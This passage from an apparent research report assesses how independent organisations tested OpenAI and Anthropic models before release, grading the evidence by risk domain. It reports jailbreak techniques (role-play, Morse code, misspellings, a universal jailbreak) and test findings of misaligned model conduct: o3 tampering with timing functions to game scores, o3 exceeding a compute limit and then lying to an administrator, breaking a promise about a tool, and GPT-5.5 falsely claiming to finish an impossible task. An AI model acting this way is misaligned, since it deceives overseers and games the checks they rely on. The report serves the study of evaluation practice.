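Both exercises are safeguard tests because they measured whether o1 would produce unsafe output with its protections on. A 5% success rate for malicious code does not show whether the code worked or whether o1 could break into a computer system. The self-harm results show how often attackers obtained forbidden text, but not how o1 would affect a user in distress.

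On the grading scale, Gray Swan's work counts as an outside test with a reported result, although OpenAI's moderation tool scored part of it. The Red Teaming Network's work counts as an outside contribution because OpenAI set up the comparison and analysed the ratings.

### Outside contributions to the tracked categories

Many outsiders contributed to OpenAI's CBRN tests. The table lists the main contributions and some of the results. For tests meant to measure the worst case, OpenAI used a version of o1 without safety training.

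| Contributor | Contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy | Helped write questions on making a biological threat, including practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | On the practical questions, o1 beat the median expert (57%) but not the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| SecureBio | 350 questions on fixing problems in virology experiments | o1 scored 59% |
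| 46 biology experts | Compared model answers with answers written by other experts | o1 won 75% of comparisons on accuracy |
| Six biology experts | Used o1 for a week to answer questions about biological threats | All six found it significantly useful beyond the internet |
| Signature Science, a national security contractor | Designed and rated 34 scenarios about new chemical or biological weapons | 22 rated medium risk and 12 low |
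| Nine nuclear and radiological specialists | Held and rated 42 conversations about weapons | 32 rated low risk and 10 medium |
| Jake Hecla, a nuclear security researcher at MIT | Wrote two sets of multiple-choice questions | o1 scored 70% on the set requiring expert knowledge |

OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which met its threshold for medium risk. It did not think o1 enabled non-experts to create one, because that requires hands-on laboratory skills.

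Signature Science's work came closest to an outside test because its experts designed the scenarios and rated the results. But OpenAI commissioned the exercise, supplied the risk thresholds, and decided what the ratings meant for the release.

OpenAI's procedure for the nuclear work could affect the outside experts' results. OpenAI trained the specialists on its thresholds and tested their understanding with a 20-question quiz. It then sent any conversation they rated high or above to more experts for review. All four conversations reviewed this way ended up rated low or medium. The card describes no such review for conversations first rated low or medium, so the procedure as described could correct an overly alarming rating but not an overly reassuring one. OpenAI used no classified information and said a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy.

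Persuasion received the same medium rating with much less outside involvement. OpenAI had people rate human and model replies to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. A reply from o1 had roughly an 80–90% chance of being more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply. In another test, people chose between short political messages written by different models. OpenAI also ran two games between AI models. In one, o1 played a con artist and got GPT-4o to hand over money in 27% of conversations.

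People outside OpenAI rated the arguments, but only as participants in the company's experiments. They did not supply expertise or examine its methods, so the persuasion tests count as internal only. This use of the scale is debatable, since OpenAI needed outsiders to produce the data.

OpenAI also tested hacking skills itself, using more than a hundred capture-the-flag exercises. Given 12 attempts at each exercise, o1 solved 46% at the high-school level and 13% at both the college and professional levels. An in-house expert checked that the harder exercises required real skill. Outside red teamers also covered cybersecurity, but the only cyber finding the card attributes to them is Gray Swan's figure for malicious code.

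### The GPT-4o card

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes a similar division of work. METR tested autonomy, Apollo Research tested scheming, Gryphon Scientific helped design the biology questions, and OpenAI ran the hacking tests alone. The Safety Advisory Group recommended a borderline medium rating for persuasion and low ratings for the other three categories.

METR and Apollo tested GPT-4o after OpenAI had released the version that produces text, so their findings, which appear in the card, came too late to inform that release. METR ran an agent on 86 tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo tested abilities a model would need to scheme, such as reasoning about itself and about other people's beliefs. GPT-4o could answer questions about beliefs but was weak at using such reasoning to act, and Apollo thought it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic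 scheming. Four months later, the o1 card reported actual scheming in test scenarios.

The GPT-4o card also describes broader red teaming by more than 100 people, who between them spoke 45 languages and tested the model in four phases from March to June 2024. Some worried that false information would be more convincing in an emotional voice. OpenAI studied persuasion by surveying more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. This study of human opinion was larger than any in the o1 card, but no outside organisation ran it.

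### The dispute over which o1 OpenAI tested

In the first version of the o1 card, published on release day, OpenAI (2024) did not specify which checkpoint each test used. It warned only that results for the model in public use might vary slightly.

Readers soon noticed that o1 had scored worse than o1-preview on some of OpenAI's own tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run its preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. The blogger thezvi quoted the exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and argued that OpenAI had released one model and published safety results for another.

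On 19 December OpenAI settled part of the dispute by adding a section to the card. The company had used a near-final checkpoint for outside red teaming and the preparedness tests, and the version released on 5 December for its own tests of forbidden content, jailbreaks and bias. So thezvi was right about the tests of dangerous capabilities but wrong to extend the criticism to almost the whole card. He had also wrongly presumed that METR tested the final model, when it had used an earlier checkpoint.

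OpenAI argued that its results still applied because the underlying model was the same and the later changes only slightly improved formatting and instruction-following. The argument is reasonable for tests of knowledge, such as multiple-choice virology questions. It is weaker for tasks in which the model uses a computer, because an agent that writes a command in the wrong format can fail even if its plan is good. OpenAI itself attributed o1-preview's higher scores on hacking exercises largely to better instruction-following.

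The two sides also disagreed about the purpose of the tests. Roon said that preparedness tests were meant more to certify that a model is not dangerous than to measure its abilities strictly. In reply, thezvi argued that certifying this requires an upper bound on what the model can do, while OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound. That objection is strong, and METR's experience with spurious failures supports it. However, OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model rated medium, so rating o1 one level too low in cybersecurity or autonomy would not have changed the decision to release it. Thezvi thought an error of that size was plausible but would have been surprised if o1 deserved a high rating.

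### The US and UK institutes' joint report

US AISI and UK AISI ran separate tests of o1 in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. They shared initial findings with OpenAI before o1's release, according to their technical report (2024). They compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newer of which they had also tested before its release.

The institutes received a version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version and had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their agent software to compensate, as METR had. They warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher, and that readers should not treat their results as a judgment on whether o1 was safe to release.

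**Cybersecurity.** The US institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the next-best model. It solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography. No model solved a challenge that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes in the original competition. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed records of the attempts.

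The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, which made it less likely that the models had seen the answers in training. On challenges at the level of a technical person without security expertise, o1 solved 79% and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. On those at the level of someone with one to three years' experience in security, o1 solved 36% and Claude solved 46%. (The report's summary of its cyber findings gives 46% for o1 at the higher level, but its detailed results give 36%, as does US AISI and UK AISI's shorter *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.) The challenges did not cover social engineering, and few required the skills of an experienced professional.

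**Biology.** The US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks. Without extra tools, o1 did worse than human experts at everything except interpreting tables from research papers. With DNA analysis software, it came close to expert level on questions about DNA and protein sequences. When the institute rewrote some of these questions to require o1 to write its own answers, its scores generally fell, which suggests the multiple-choice format had helped it.

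The US institute remained unsure how these abilities related to real-world risk and thought studies of people doing laboratory work with AI help would be more informative. The UK institute also tested o1 in biology but withheld its findings.

**Software and AI development.** The US institute asked o1 to improve machine learning programs, scoring the original program as 0% and the best human result as 100%. o1 scored 48% on average, compared with 49% for the best of the other models. In the UK institute's tests, o1 completed 50% of software engineering tasks and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 67%, but both completed only 2% of the machine learning tasks. o1 succeeded in three of ten attempts at a longer task, which was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that would steal users' access keys. METR had supplied just over half of the task groups in the UK tests, so this evidence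 is not fully independent of METR's own.

The institutes found o1 roughly equal overall to the models they compared it with, except that it was better at cryptography challenges. This is reassuring about the extra risk from releasing o1, if the comparison models were acceptably safe and tool problems did not hide much of o1's ability.

### How the joint report changes the grades

OpenAI does not specify which domains the institutes tested, so a reader of the card alone cannot count their tests toward any domain. The table shows the best grade for each domain before and after counting the joint report.

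| Risk domain | OpenAI's rating | Grade from the card alone | Grade with the joint report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Medium | Outside contribution | Outside test with a reported result |
| Nuclear and radiological | Low | Outside contribution | Unchanged |
| Cyber | Low | Outside test with a reported result for safeguards; internal only for capabilities | Outside test with a reported result for both |
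| Autonomy and AI research | Low | Outside test with a reported result | Unchanged, with two more testers |
| Misalignment | Not tracked | Outside test with a reported result | Unchanged |
| Persuasion | Medium | Internal only | Unchanged |
| Social and user harms | Not tracked | Outside test with a reported result, for safeguards only | Unchanged |

The joint report adds most in cyber, with two independent measurements of hacking skill to supplement OpenAI's own. The higher grade for biology is based on weaker evidence. LAB-Bench covers general laboratory work and no chemistry, while the questions from Gryphon Scientific and the scenarios from Signature Science dealt directly with weapons. For biological weapons, the outside contributions in OpenAI's card are therefore more relevant than the published outside test, although they are less independent. The UK institute's unpublished findings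 might have been both relevant and independent.

OpenAI does not explain in the card why it left out the institutes' results. The institutes had shared only initial findings when OpenAI first published the card, so timing may have been one reason. But they published their report on 18 December, and when OpenAI revised the card the next day to add the section on checkpoints, it still described their evaluations as "not included in this report".

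## GPT-5: outside testing at OpenAI in 2025

Nine outside organisations tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025: SecureBio, Pattern Labs, METR, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, Microsoft's AI Red Team, and the US and UK government institutes. None of their remits included persuasion or nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI's use of outside testers had grown over the year. In February it asked red teamers to try to get bad advice from a research tool, and by April the system card for o3 had a full section on third-party assessments.

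### Deep research and GPT-4.5

Deep research is an agent that searches the web in many steps and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, published on 25 February 2025, reports that the company asked outside red teamers to test privacy, disallowed content, and dangerous, risky or regulated advice (such as medical or legal advice). It also asked them to try jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page that the model might follow as if they came from the user.

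The red teamers got past some refusals with role-play, euphemisms, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. One red teamer used the agent to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. In a separate exercise on risky advice, such as help with planning an attack, red teamers ranked answers from several models by safety. They ranked deep research as safer than GPT-4o in 59% of comparisons and safer than o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, in 45%.

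All of this work tested safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated deep research medium risk in all four tracked categories, making it the first OpenAI model to reach medium in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not name hacking among the areas for its red teamers.

Two days later OpenAI (2025) released GPT-4.5. It had tested the model on two sets of difficult prompts from red teaming o3-mini and deep research, rather than organising new human red teaming. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe output on 51% of the first set and 46% of the second. OpenAI said it reused the prompts because no model was close to a perfect score on them.

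Reusing prompts takes little effort and allows comparison over time, but it favours some models over others. The first set contained conversations chosen because they had succeeded against o3-mini, which scored only 26% on it. A fixed set also cannot reveal a weakness that only the new model has. On the grading scale, this testing is an outside contribution.

Two organisations tested GPT-4.5 itself. Apollo Research found that it scored between GPT-4o and o1 on scheming. METR had an early checkpoint for seven days and estimated its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at about 30 minutes. OpenAI also shared some of its internal results with METR, whose quick experiments seemed in line with them. METR thought this kind of checking was promising, but warned that tests run after training give only limited assurance that a model is safe.

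OpenAI measured GPT-4.5's persuasiveness with two games between AI models. GPT-4.5 persuaded GPT-4o to hand over money in 57% of conversations in the first game, and got it to say a secret codeword 72% of the time in the second. OpenAI said it was reconsidering these tests because real influence also depends on personalised messages, wide distribution and repeated exposure. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its revised Preparedness Framework. None of the outside assessments OpenAI describes for o3 covers persuasion, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has no persuasion test.

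### o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI (2025) released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, the first under the revised framework. Its three tracked categories were biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework no longer tracked nuclear and radiological weapons, which the old CBRN category had covered. The Safety Advisory Group found that neither model reached the "high" threshold in any category.

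METR spent 15 days testing the autonomy of earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini. It estimated time horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini, longer than those of other public models and longer than METR had projected. METR had updated its tasks, so these figures are not directly comparable with its earlier work.

METR also caught o3 reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. This happened in roughly 1% of attempts but was much more common in some tasks. In 5 of 24 runs of a task to make a program run faster on a graphics processor, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded almost no time. METR counted successful hacks as failures when it calculated the time horizon.

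This finding is also evidence about misalignment, although METR had set out to measure ability. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that models that cheat in this way know the user would not want it and do it anyway. METR saw no sign of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in o3's outputs, but said outputs alone might not be enough to detect it. Reliable detection would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

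Apollo Research was the only outside organisation that tested the two models for scheming, and it used the same approach as for o1. In one scenario, a model had 100 computing credits for an urgent job that needed more, and it was told not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, it falsely claimed to have stayed within the original limit. In another scenario, o3 promised not to use a certain tool in exchange for administrator rights, then used the tool.

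Both models scored lower than o1 on scheming, and Apollo thought they were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through scheming. OpenAI's summary reports that o3 sometimes deceives people but gives no rates for o3 or o4-mini, whereas the o1 card gave a percentage for each kind of behaviour. Apollo also instructed o3 to sabotage other AI models and found it capable of doing so, for example by planting backdoors. Because o3 was following instructions, this test measured only its ability to sabotage.

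Pattern Labs (later renamed Irregular) tested both models on cybersecurity with 36 hacking challenges in three areas: evading detection, attacking a simulated network, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

| Measure | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in evasion | 51% | 51% |
| Average success in network attack | 29% | 25% |
| Average success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 29% | 34% |
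| Easy challenges solved | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Medium challenges solved | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. It noticed that o3 sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and abandoned a strategy that was working. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. Given 12 attempts at each professional-level capture-the-flag exercise, o3 solved 59% of them, but it could not complete either of two simulated network attacks unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code. The Frontier Model Forum uses "robustness" to mean this kind of agreement between organisations using different methods.

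OpenAI gave the US government's institute early access to test cyber and biological capabilities. The UK government's institute tested cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, autonomy, and an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI named these domains in the GPT-5 card, which it had not done in the o1 card, but the section on outside assessments again has no findings from either institute.

The lack of published independent findings matters most in biology, the domain OpenAI considered closest to its high threshold. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross that threshold. Outsiders only contributed to OpenAI's own biology results. SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific supplied questions, as they had for o1, and the scores of 19 scientists with PhDs served as a comparison.

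### The nine testers of GPT-5

OpenAI described each GPT-5 tester's assignment in its response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The table sorts those assignments into the seven risk domains.

| Risk domain | Outside testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | SecureBio, CAISI, UK AISI, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Capabilities (the first three) and safeguards (all but SecureBio) |
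| Nuclear and radiological | None listed | – |
| Cyber | Pattern Labs, CAISI, UK AISI | Capabilities; the two institutes also tested safeguards |
| Autonomy and AI research | METR | Automation of AI research; "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates beyond human control |
| Misalignment | Apollo Research, METR | Covert and deceptive actions (Apollo); strategic sabotage (METR) |
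| Persuasion | None listed | – |
| Social and user harms | Microsoft AI Red Team | Content safety and psychosocial harms |

Five of the nine organisations worked on biological or chemical risks. SecureBio used fixed question sets, tasks for agents, long written answers and manual red teaming. Fixed questions can show that a model knows why an experiment failed, and agent tasks can show whether it can use that knowledge over many steps. OpenAI says the outside work on GPT-5 included the Virology Capabilities Test and a test of whether the model's laboratory plans were feasible. Neither OpenAI's account nor the Future of Life Institute's gives SecureBio's scores.

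Gray Swan and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, looked for jailbreaks and tried to get past the protections against biological weapons. Gray Swan also tested prompt injection, and FAR.AI attacked the whole system, meaning the model and the filters around it. A jailbreak that works on the model alone may fail against the whole system because a filter catches the answer.

Pattern Labs tested the same three areas of hacking it had tested for o3. CAISI and the UK institute each tested cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, along with safeguards. The UK institute had tested o3's autonomy but isn't listed as testing GPT-5's, which left METR as the only outside tester in that area.

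According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI wrote the summary of the evaluators' key findings. On that account, the biological and chemical, cyber, autonomy, and misalignment domains qualify for the top grade, which requires an outside test with a reported result. Social and user harms would also qualify, but only because of Microsoft's work.

### Access and timing

OpenAI gave outside testers more access for GPT-5 than it had in earlier years. Testers received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, whereas ARC never had the final version of GPT-4. The highest level of access was a helpful-only or base model without filters. Some organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI had withheld from Apollo when it tested o1. OpenAI says this allowed testers to find cases of sandbagging or scheming that might show up only in the reasoning.

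The longest continuous access that any outside tester had to GPT-5 before release was still only between two and three weeks, at best slightly more than the 15 days METR had for o3. UK AISI's most thorough tests can take several weeks, and three weeks leaves little time to follow up an unexpected result.

The outside tests also finished only after OpenAI had deployed GPT-5 broadly inside the company. This is a minor problem for jailbreaks, since most people who might misuse the model did not have it yet. It matters more for sabotage and the automation of AI research, because those harms could begin inside the company. Findings on these risks could inform the public release, but they came too late to inform the decision to let OpenAI's staff use the model.

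### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR investigated whether GPT-5 or a slightly better model could cause a catastrophic loss of control. It considered three routes: speeding up AI research, replicating without permission, and sabotaging its developers' work. In each case, a low test score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, so METR added two checks to its usual measurements.

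METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, and it also found many cases of the model cheating on tasks. METR had lacked this kind of evidence for o3 and could say only that it had seen nothing suspicious in that model's outputs.

The second check was an "assurance checklist", a set of questions for OpenAI about facts that could make METR's results misleading. For example, if a developer had trained a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, finding nothing incriminating there would mean little, and an outsider might have no way to learn about the training except by asking. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in both its capability measurements and its monitoring. The checklist relies on evidence from the company being assessed,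 which is a weakness. It is still better than an unstated assumption, because a company that answers falsely has misled a named evaluator on a specific point.

METR called the evaluation a big step forward but said the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable.

### The time horizon: from 138 to 214 minutes

METR's original estimate of GPT-5's time horizon was 138 minutes. To calculate a time horizon, METR records how long tasks take skilled people, or estimates it, and has the model attempt them. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

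chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The horizon for 80% success is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 138 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. The table gives the results for GPT-5 and o3 in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

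| Model | Original estimate | January 2026 estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |

GPT-5's increase was the largest that METR listed, although the model had not changed. METR had expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. It had also switched to Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. METR attributes most of the changes across models to the new tasks and random variation, and a relatively small share to the software.

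The new estimate lies inside the old interval, so the two are consistent. But under a safety rule with a three-hour threshold, GPT-5 would have been below the threshold in August 2025 and above it in January 2026. The upper end of the new interval is eight hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the human times for the rest, so the figures for capable models are less certain than the intervals suggest.

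The 214-minute estimate is out of date. On 3 March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which had included a penalty term that pulled estimates away from the best fit to the data. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

A long time horizon also does not translate directly into useful work. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. When METR then gave a small set of the tasks to an AI agent, the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed manual review. The trial predates GPT-5, but these results are a reason for caution about any score that depends on automatic marking.

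### Is Microsoft an outsider?

Microsoft's AI Red Team tested GPT-5 for "frontier harms", content safety and psychosocial harms (those affecting users' mental health and relationships). Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells access to OpenAI's models through the Azure cloud service.

Microsoft meets the definition of an outside tester because it is a separate company with its own staff. It also has a commercial reason to look hard for some problems, since it may face complaints and lawsuits if a model it sells produces abusive content or harms a vulnerable user.

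However, Microsoft has a large stake in the result. If its findings had delayed GPT-5, Microsoft would have had to wait to sell the model, and its investment in OpenAI might have lost value. By contrast, METR takes no payment for evaluations, and a government institute does not profit from a release. Microsoft's work therefore deserves the same grade as other outside tests but less weight as an independent opinion.

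Microsoft, which is not independent of OpenAI, is the only organisation listed as testing GPT-5 for social and user harms. Its lack of independence would matter little in biology, which had several outside testers. Here it means that no independent organisation is listed as having examined how the model treats a user in distress.

### Who decides what the public learns

Outside testers need OpenAI's approval to publish work done before the model's release, because that work falls under a non-disclosure agreement, but anyone can test the released model independently and publish without permission.

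OpenAI summarizes each evaluator's main findings in the system card and asks the evaluator to confirm the summary's accuracy before release. The card may also include excerpts that both sides have agreed on or written. OpenAI has the final say over what appears in the card, so an evaluator cannot require it to include a finding.

OpenAI says it reviews testers' own publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the contract excerpts it published in November 2025 do not limit its grounds for refusing approval. Other clauses may set such limits, but OpenAI has not published the full contracts.

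The excerpts make the outputs of "Non-Public Models" confidential, a term that includes any version or snapshot OpenAI has not released by the date of publication. Once GPT-5 came out, outputs of the released version no longer fell under this definition. Early checkpoints and helpful-only versions, which best reveal what a model can do without its safeguards, are never released, so results from them stay confidential unless OpenAI approves their publication. A separate excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for information other than trade secrets, but by then newer models have usually replaced the one in question.

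Under these terms, readers cannot tell whether an evaluator had nothing more to say or did not get approval to say it. The terms do not show that OpenAI has suppressed anything. METR published its full GPT-5 report, and a biosecurity tester may have good reason to keep some results private.

### GPT-5.5: outside results for cyber, none for AI self-improvement

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026) reports outside testers' findings at greater length than the o3 card, but these findings cover fewer domains than the GPT-5 tests did.

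| Risk domain | Grade for the GPT-5.5 card | Named outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Outside test with a reported result | SecureBio, CAISI |
| Nuclear and radiological | Not reported | – |
| Cyber | Outside test with a reported result | Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI |
| Autonomy and AI research | Internal only | – |
| Misalignment | Outside test with a reported result | Apollo Research |
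| Persuasion | Not reported | – |
| Social and user harms | Internal only | – |

In biology, SecureBio spent a week testing two pre-release checkpoints with filters off. The later checkpoint beat every human expert score on SecureBio's fixed question sets. Results on agent tasks were less conclusive, partly because the model often refused. CAISI worked with other government bodies on scenarios in which the model might help biology experts. It found no broad increase in dangerous capability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

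In cyber testing, Irregular reported average success rates of 98% in network attack, 92% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 54% in evasion. o3 had scored 29% in each of the first two, although the challenges may have changed. Irregular now thought the model would give significant help to a novice or moderately skilled attacker, and some help even to a highly skilled one.

The UK institute tested GPT-5.5 on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. The institute estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. The model completed it in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result may apply only to small, poorly protected organisations.

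The institute also tested the cyber safeguards. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that produced forbidden output for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the fix because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI had the final say over the card and still included this unfavourable result.

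Apollo tested for misalignment by giving the model reasons to do badly on purpose. The model did not sandbag, and it scored 99.6% on one test that rewarded a score below 50%. However, in 52% of the samples from that test, it wrote that it might be in an evaluation, and in some it named the type of test. A model that recognises a sandbagging test may behave well for that reason. Apollo also gave the model an impossible programming task, and the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

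In the card's table of contents, OpenAI lists outside evaluations under cyber and sandbagging, but only four tests under AI self-improvement. All four are its own:

- reproducing changes that staff had made to a large internal code repository;
- competing in 30 machine learning competitions;
- finding 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, on which GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%;
- diagnosing 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, on which the best model, the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 5.8%.

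OpenAI concluded from these results that GPT-5.5 had not reached its high threshold, which it defines as the equivalent of a capable mid-career research engineer. Three of the four tests use the company's actual work, which makes the tests realistic but means outsiders cannot repeat them without access to OpenAI's private code and records.

In related tests, Apollo found that GPT-5.5 was better at sabotage than earlier models and beat people on every hard sabotage task for which Apollo had human scores. But Apollo did not measure whether the model could speed up AI research. METR had tested GPT-5 for that ability eight months earlier. It may have tested GPT-5.5 as well, but OpenAI reports no such test in the card and does not explain the change.

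## Claude 3 to Claude Opus 4.5: outside testing at Anthropic

Governments did much of the outside testing of Anthropic's models after Claude 2. The US nuclear weapons agency formed a testing partnership with Anthropic in February 2024, a month before the release of Claude 3. The US and UK institutes jointly tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later Claude Opus 4. The main outside findings in the Opus 4 card came from the consultancy Deloitte, on biology, and from Apollo Research, on misalignment. Among outside tests, only those of misalignment have their own section in the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

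### Nuclear risk and the NNSA

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a formal partnership in which the agency evaluates the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic runs no evaluations of its own in this domain.

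To protect sensitive nuclear information, the NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so the company may not know exactly what a model got right. The two organisations use the results to develop safety measures together, but Anthropic does not publish the results.

For o1, by contrast, OpenAI hired its own specialists and published their ratings, but acknowledged that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy. Anthropic had arranged testing by the department ten months earlier. Although the department is better qualified than OpenAI's specialists, readers learn more from OpenAI's card.

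On the grading scale, the NNSA's work counts as an outside test without a reported result. That grade is uncertain for any particular model because Anthropic does not say which versions of Claude the agency tested.

### The joint government test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgraded version with the same name on 22 October. US AISI and UK AISI tested the upgraded version for a limited period before its release and shared their initial findings with Anthropic. On 19 November, they published a technical report and a shorter overview, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two institutes had never before shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model.

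Each institute ran its own tests. They compared the model with the June version, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, in a loop:

1. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools, and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed a command.
3. The software ran the command in an isolated computing environment and added the output to the record.

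The loop continued until the model finished or ran out of time. Staff tried each test on a practice set of tasks and fixed any prompts or tools that were limiting the model's performance before they ran the full set.

| Domain | US institute's method | UK institute's method | Result for the October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | LAB-Bench, multiple-choice questions on practical research | Withheld | Without tools, below human experts on everything except tables from research papers; with tools, above them on DNA and protein sequences |
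| Cyber | Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges | Public and private tasks in finding vulnerabilities, network operations and attack planning | 90% of the UK challenges at the level of a technical non-expert, 46% at the level of one to three years' experience |
| Software and AI development | MLAgentBench, a set of machine learning tasks | Agent tasks in reasoning, software and AI development | 67% of the UK software engineering tasks, 2% of the machine learning tasks |
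| Safeguards | HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, combined with several attack methods | Publicly known attacks, and attacks on the model working as an agent | The US institute got past them in most cases, and the UK institute did so routinely |

The cyber and software percentages come from the institutes' later report on o1, which included the October version of Claude for comparison. US AISI and UK AISI expected real users to find additional ways around the safeguards and to bypass them more thoroughly than the institutes' own testers had.

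The institutes reported a standard error with each average score, which they calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. If a model solves half of 40 pass-or-fail challenges, the standard error is about 0.5 / √40, or 8 percentage points. A different set of 40 equally hard challenges could easily have produced a score of 42% or 58%, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

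The testers had also tuned their agent software mainly for the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This made them less likely to miss a dangerous improvement in the new model, but may have made the other models look worse than they were. US AISI and UK AISI spent far less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it, so a user with a larger budget might get better results. Both institutes warned readers not to treat the findings as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

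*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, takes a harsher view of the report, arguing that the biology and safeguard results both reveal significant shortcomings. The criticism fits the safeguards, which the testers bypassed with attacks that were already public, better than it fits the biology results. LAB-Bench measures ordinary research skills, which matter for weapons only indirectly, and the UK institute kept its biology findings private, as it later did with o1.

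### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Anthropic's safety levels

From 2025, most of the outside work in Anthropic's cards relates to the company's decision about which AI Safety Level (ASL) to assign each model under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each level is a set of required safeguards and security measures. For weapons risks, a model needs ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. ASL-4 concerns models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

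Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 in February 2025. Outsiders contributed to several of its biology tests, and Anthropic reports the scores again in the Opus 4 card for comparison:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the average expert score of 22.1% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test.
- It outperformed experts on 18 of 33 questions about biological weapons that Deloitte had written.
- People who used it to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon scored 1.53 times as high as people with only the internet, according to Deloitte's updated scoring rubric.

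All three count only as outside contributions, because Anthropic ran the evaluations and interpreted the scores. They are still informative, especially the last, which measured what people could do with the model's help.

### Who designed, ran and judged the Opus 4 biology tests

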